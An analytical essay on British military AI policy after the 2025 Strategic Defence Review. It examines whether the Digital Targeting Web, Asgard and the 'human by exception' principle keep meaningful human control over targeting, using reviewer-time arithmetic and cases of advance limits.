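The Strategic Defence Review's main reason for the change was the war in Ukraine. Healey wrote in the foreword that drones now killed more people there than traditional artillery, and that whoever got new technology to their forces quickest would win. The Review described innovation cycles of days and weeks, while the ministry took an average of six and a half years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. Cheap weapons could also damage or exhaust expensive ones. This mattered to the UK because its regular forces had shrunk from over 311,000 in the Cold War to about 136,000, and it had given much of its artillery to Ukraine.

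They also pointed to China's rapid rearmament and the United States' shift in attention towards Asia. A member of the review team gave a similar account in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) and called the vision a "radical strategic shift" in how Britain must find, buy and use technology.

Healey's claim about casualties in Ukraine is strong evidence for buying uncrewed weapons in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about how far those weapons should act alone. It covers all drones, including those flown by human pilots as well as those that find their own targets. The Strategic Defence Review often uses the phrase "uncrewed and autonomous", which obscures the difference between the two.

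Another reason for urgency was how little the 2022 strategy had achieved. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* described the British defence AI sector as under-developed and called for "both practical and cultural change" (Horton, 2025, *MOD need to tackle challenges to make AI work*). The committee said the ministry spoke of AI as transformative but did "not behave as though this is the case" (The Stack, *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*). It also said the Chinese and US governments each spent four times as much on AI as the British government, and advised against trying to match them (Rozouvan and Barton, *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped*).

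The Strategic Defence Review reached much the same verdict five months later. It said that lost funding, inconsistent technical standards and a persistent shortage of digital skills had held the ministry back, and that progress on new ways of fighting amounted to small-scale experiments and a few valuable purchases. The 2022 aim of becoming "AI ready" was meant to close such gaps. By mid-2025 the ministry had detailed rules for military AI but lacked much of the equipment and expertise to use AI widely, which helps to explain why the Review concentrated on delivery.

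The MPs also left ethics aside. Emma Lewell-Buck, who led the inquiry, told the Commons that the Lords had already covered it in their report on AI in weapons (Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025)). Leaving it to the Lords was sensible, but it meant that the two main public assessments of British military AI in 2025 both dealt with capability. The government, meanwhile, had turned down several of the Lords' central requests.

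### What the critics said

The objection closest to the 2022 promise concerns speed. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an essay by a scholar of military ethics, warns that AI targeting can erode moral restraint by replacing moral reasoning with technical processes. It argues that a person working with AI is part of a joint system of thought, which is much harder to control than a tank. The ministry's example of the ship answers this objection only where delay would be fatal. A second reply is that the reviewers mostly wanted decision support, with people still choosing. This reply is weaker than it looks because, as the Patriot cases of 2003 suggest, a person who has seconds to approve a computer's suggestion may do little more than agree.

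The same essay disputes the promise of "greater accuracy". Accuracy can mean hitting the chosen target or identifying the right one. A guided drone may hit the vehicle its operator chose far more reliably than a shell would, but a drone whose software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will hit the bus just as reliably. Ukraine's drones are good evidence of accuracy in hitting targets, but the reviewers offered no evidence of accuracy in identifying them.

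Other critics thought the reviewers had overrated the technology. Caithness Business's *The UK is gearing up for autonomous warfare*, published two weeks after the review, argues that true autonomy is still rare in combat and will remain so, and that even drone swarms would need programmers and operators behind the front. It also argues that the reviewers ignored the need for large numbers of troops. It puts Ukraine's front-line combat forces at about 300,000 and Russian casualties at about 800,000. The reviewers wanted a British Army of at least 100,000, including reserves.

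The reviewers opposed further cuts, wanted 20% more active reservists when money allowed, and assumed that Britain would fight a major power only alongside its NATO allies, so it is unfair to say they ignored the shortage of forces. But the shortage is real. In *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, welcomed the review's realism about people and stockpiles but still called the forces "worryingly small" for a major industrial war. The prediction that autonomy will stay rare is less certain, given how quickly the software is improving.

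The complaint about vague targets is the hardest to answer. RUSI asked what tenfold lethality meant and noted that the reviewers had set no mix of aircraft for the RAF. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* described the review as strong on rhetoric and as a return to the "Revolution in Military Affairs", an older theory that information technology would transform war. The ministry replied by listing practical steps, such as better surveillance and faster targeting, according to UK Defence Journal's *Army promises tenfold increase in lethality*. The reviewers said they deliberately set no final shape for the forces because any fixed design would soon be out of date.

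Neither answer explains how to tell when lethality has risen tenfold. A brigade that destroys as many targets as before, but from five times the distance, might count as five times as lethal or no more lethal. The reviewers asked the ministry to establish a measure of lethality, so the goal was set before there was a way to check it. RUSI was still working on the problem ten months later, in *Measuring Lethality* (2026). The reviewers also asked for measures of productivity and of the economic benefits of defence spending, but not of how often a system picks the wrong target.

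## Does the targeting system now being built keep people in control?

Of the projects meant to meet the review's demand for faster decisions, the Digital Targeting Web is the most closely tied to the firing of weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence announced it in May 2025, shortly before the review was published, and presented it as a lesson from Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had halted an encircling Russian advance early in the war because they could find, target and attack the enemy quickly and at scale.

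POST describes the web as a series of connected systems with three kinds of parts. Sensors, such as radars and drones, detect possible targets. "Deciders" analyse the sensor data and choose a response, and POST's definition does not specify that they are people. "Effectors" carry out the response. Most effectors are weapons, but they also include jammers.

POST illustrates the web with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones heading for a British base on an island and shoots some down. The ship's data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby RAF jet to destroy the rest. In the second, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon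 nearby.

People do the confirming in the first case, and the drone does it in the second. The second case ends before the shot, and POST doesn't say who orders the weapon to fire. If the commander studies the drone's pictures and then gives the order, this is ordinary human control with better equipment. The web could also work without that step. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), describes a hypothetical drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. It concludes that "there would be no human involvement in the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Soldiers might still load and fire the gun, but they would have only a grid reference.

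### Asgard, the Army's part

The Army has already tried out Asgard, its part of the web. Asgard uses AI to help identify and rank targets detected by any sensor, including a soldier's eyes, and then suggests weapons for destroying them. A senior officer told Janes that the digital targeting chain used to take hours or even days and now takes seconds or minutes. French and Estonian troops used Asgard during Hedgehog, a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025.

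In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies with four-year Asgard contracts. It called their product "decision-supporting capabilities", while Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* called it autonomous targeting. The ministry's term fits the tender better because, as Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* points out, the tender was for software to support military targeting decisions, in the "Decide" element of the cycle. But this is also the stage where a person's judgement matters most under the 2022 policy, and if the whole chain takes thirty seconds, the person has less than that to disagree with the software.

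### Money and dates

According to Janes, the Defence Investment Plan's funding for the web up to the financial year 2029/30 includes £740 million to connect sensors, deciders and effectors, and £420 million for the "digital backbone", the shared networks and data services underneath. The total of £1.16 billion is in line with what Healey had promised in the review. The plan puts about £5.5 billion into the backbone as a whole.

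The backbone is also the most likely cause of delay, because plans to deliver it are behind schedule, according to POST. RUSI's October 2025 paper *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* identifies another risk, that a supplier could skew the web's standards in favour of its own products, because the ministry relies on industry experts to shape the web and lead the setting of those standards.

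With weeks left to deliver the minimum version due in 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published on 3 November, found significant progress and strong foundations, but also gaps. It recommended more authority and resources for the web's leaders, more people with digital skills, and publication of the technical standards suppliers would have to meet. A system at that stage could meet the 2027 deadline for the full web in some form, but the vision its planners set out is for 2030.

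### The push of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 Healey and the ministry's most senior officers and officials wrote to everyone in defence. Their letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to bring AI to the front line. The taskforce has four jobs:

- combine intelligence from many sources quickly and with "a high degree of assurance";
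- build a live picture of radio and radar signals, for use where the enemy is jamming;
- automate parts of military planning;
- develop swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

The problem of human control is greatest with the swarms, because one person cannot steer dozens of drones separately. The letter refers to AI "applied responsibly and ethically" but does not mention human control. Its list of actions on people and culture ends with a promise to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework. Most of the other actions concern adoption, such as having staff use AI every day, including it in major exercises, and having managers set objectives for it.

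The signatories also wanted the US government's help in getting access to the most advanced American models, and hoped to make these available at every level of secrecy. They proposed working with the AI Security Institute, a British government body, on ways to evaluate any model from any supplier. The British government had already partnered with the American company Palantir in September 2025, with investment of up to £750 million. The signatories cited Ukraine as an example, writing that its experience showed Britain must "go faster".

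They also promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with detailed plans from each part of the ministry, but set no date for it. Healey then resigned, his successor Dan Jarvis was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, and Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). But by October the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

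### "Human by exception"

The clearest sign of how the web's designers think about human control is in slides they showed to suppliers at an industry day in March 2026. Their "strategic principles" included "automation by default, human by exception" and that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues quoted both in August. On 13 November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the first as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

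An autonomous system, in the sense used in JSP 936, can choose what to do. Software that converts a radar report into a standard format is only automated, and nobody would want a soldier to do that by hand.

Neither version of the principle specifies which targeting steps it covers. It could apply only to early ones, such as sorting data, sending a drone to take a second look, or listing the weapons within range. The ministry's description of the web as decision support favours this reading, as does JSP 936, which still requires meaningful human control. But British military doctrine defines targeting as "the command process that identifies, selects and prioritises targets", so a general principle for targeting would naturally extend to selection. Tollast and colleagues found that the practitioners who will use the web had no uniform understanding of how their jobs would change, and cited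 this principle in explaining why.

The slides therefore don't show that the ministry plans to let machines order strikes, and its own rules make that reading the less likely one. But much of the selection of targets happens before anyone orders a strike. If software sorts through a thousand detections and shows a commander ten, it has already filtered out the other 990. The commander can reject any of the ten but will probably never learn if one of the 990 was a better target than one of those shown.

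The 2022 standard allows this in principle, because it never required a person at every step, but it made human-machine teaming the default. "Human by exception" reverses that default. How much control people keep depends heavily on who decides that an exception has arisen. If commanders decide in advance, for example by reserving every target within 500 metres of a hospital for a person, they set a real limit. If the software refers a case to a person only when its confidence is low, people will see the doubtful cases and miss the confident mistakes, such as a bus that it classifies as a troop carrier with 99% confidence.

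The principle about tempo is harder to reconcile with the 2022 text. Tollast and colleagues wrote that it "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", since legal reviews and security checks add steps that take time. They argued that safeguards can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. Their paper received funding from Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, which all sell to armed forces, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect a wish for the web to fail.

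This objection goes slightly too far, because a check can be faster than the one it replaces. If software takes one second to compare a target with the list of protected sites, and an officer used to spend ten minutes doing so by telephone, the safeguard remains and the targeting cycle is shorter. "Do the legal work early and build it in" is sensible advice to engineers. But the principle also requires that law and ethics "not constrain" tempo, and the objection to that requirement is sound, because a safeguard has to be able to stop a strike, or at least delay it while someone looks again. A duty holder who refuses responsibility for a system, as the 2022 policy allows, also constrains tempo.

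### How much time does a person need?

Whether people can keep up depends on how the targets arrive. The table shows how long one person, working without a break, could spend on each target. The first figure is an illustration. The Ukrainian figure comes from the government in Kyiv, as reported by POST, and the other two come from Tollast and colleagues.

| Targets | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 300 a week | 34 minutes |
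| Nearly 900 in 12 hours, the reported American strikes at the start of the 2026 war with Iran | 48 seconds |
| 2,000 a day, the most successful strikes that Ukraine's DELTA network supported in 2025 | 43 seconds |
| 3,000 a day, one European general's ambition | 29 seconds |

The figure of 29 seconds per target assumes a single reviewer. Spending ten minutes on each of the general's 3,000 daily targets would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. An army able to strike that many targets could find 63 reviewers. If targets arrive at a steady rate, giving each one enough time is therefore mostly a matter of staffing.

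Approving each target is harder when many appear at once. If the targeting web found 2,000 at the same moment, one person spending a minute on each would need more than 33 hours, and most of the vehicles would have moved long before then. Finishing in ten minutes would take 200 trained reviewers, all connected and waiting. Live approval of each target would usually fail against a mass drone attack, or when Britain used a large swarm of its own. People would have to set limits beforehand or give up the attack.

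The staffing answer also depends on a short review being a meaningful check. During the campaign against Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and reportedly killed over 150 civilians, most of them children. Reports have blamed human error. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Drone Wars UK cites, officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in a matter of days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. The case shows that officials can formally meet a requirement for human approval while adding very little scrutiny. It can't show how often hurried reviewers fail, and slower reviewers also make mistakes.

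### When limits set beforehand are enough

Commanders already set limits in advance, with or without AI. A British targeting directive defines what forces may attack and who may take which decisions. Rules of engagement set out when forces may use their weapons, and a "No Strike List" names places they must not attack. If the web applied such limits automatically, it would be carrying out human decisions, which could count as context-appropriate involvement.

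POST's island base is a good candidate. The commander could close the airspace to civilians and then, for twenty minutes, let the web shoot down small aircraft that approach from the sea without a friendly signal. The commander could foresee nearly everything the web might attack, and a mistake would probably mean losing a drone. The suspected tank is a harder case, but possible. The commander could restrict the web for one hour to armoured vehicles on an evacuated plain, and require two sensors to agree before it fires.

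Two sensors help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each mistakes one bus in 20 for a tank. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same bus one time in 400 (20 × 20). If both depend on the same image-recognition software, they may make nearly all the same mistakes, and both would then be wrong about close to one bus in 20. A commander told only that "two sensors agree" would not know which figure applied, and so would not really know what the limit permitted.

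Geographical limits can also fail, because they restrain a drone only while it can locate itself accurately, and an enemy will try to disrupt its navigation. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by accident. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports one theory in the Latvian military that the drones were meant for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, perhaps because of Russian jamming. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference.

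Limits would fail the 2022 standard if the people who set them could not roughly predict the results. This is more likely with the web than with a single weapon, because the ministry intends the web to evolve continuously. For example, the commander of the tank ambush might approve a plan with British sensors and small guided shells. Half an hour later the web could connect an ally's radar, receive a software update and substitute a much larger rocket. Every component may have passed its own tests, and the box on the map would be the same, but nobody would have assessed this combination. If the web changed like this every day, the ministry would have to slow the changes, speed up the reassessments that JSP 936 requires, or decide that most of the changes weren't material.

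The enemy would also interfere with the commander's predictions. Tollast and colleagues note that false radio or radar signals can mislead the web, and that direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range. They expect headquarters to need images or radar pictures as well before a strike, except in remote, unpopulated areas. They think people will have to make many of these decisions in several stages, which limits how much faster targeting can become.

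### What ministers and officials say

Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that there must always be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He said this was consistent with government policy.

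He was right about the wording of the policy. The newspaper described the existing constraint as a requirement that humans always choose the targets, which is stricter than what the ministry wrote in 2022. But his reason, an enemy's indifference to the rules, is a problem because it applies equally in every context. In 2022 the ministry justified the ship's automatic defence by the speed of the incoming missile, which is specific to the context. If an enemy's indifference were enough to justify removing the person, it would justify it everywhere, and "context-appropriate" would no longer exclude anything.

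Several practitioners shared Carns's concern and told Tollast and colleagues that safeguards which slowed British forces posed an unacceptable risk when their enemies had none. In February 2026 the government began a review of the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying the regulations had to be "fit for the current era of threat". Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could significantly strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection.

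Other officials see much less novelty. One senior policymaker told Tollast and colleagues that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades, and many others regarded the web as a new version of older plans to connect the forces. This view fits the documents, since targeting still rests on long-standing British manuals and NATO doctrine, but it is less convincing about practice. In counter-terrorism campaigns, planned strikes might come once every few weeks, and ministers could follow the sensitive ones closely. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, junior commanders would have to authorise most of them.

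That kind of delegation keeps a person in charge, though one with less time, fewer advisers and perhaps no working radio link to headquarters. Tollast and colleagues want ministers to accept more of it, "or at least be more precise in the parameters they set out for targeting". Critics also say the policy lacks precision. Drone Wars UK calls the 2022 standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is too strong, because the altered tank ambush would fail that standard, but the group is right that an outsider cannot tell how the policy will work in practice.

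RUSI's November paper recommends exercises at a realistic scale to test data sharing, interoperability and results on the battlefield. The ministry could use the same exercises to measure some aspects of human control, by placing buses and ambulances among the targets and counting how many the reviewers reject in the time the targeting web allows.
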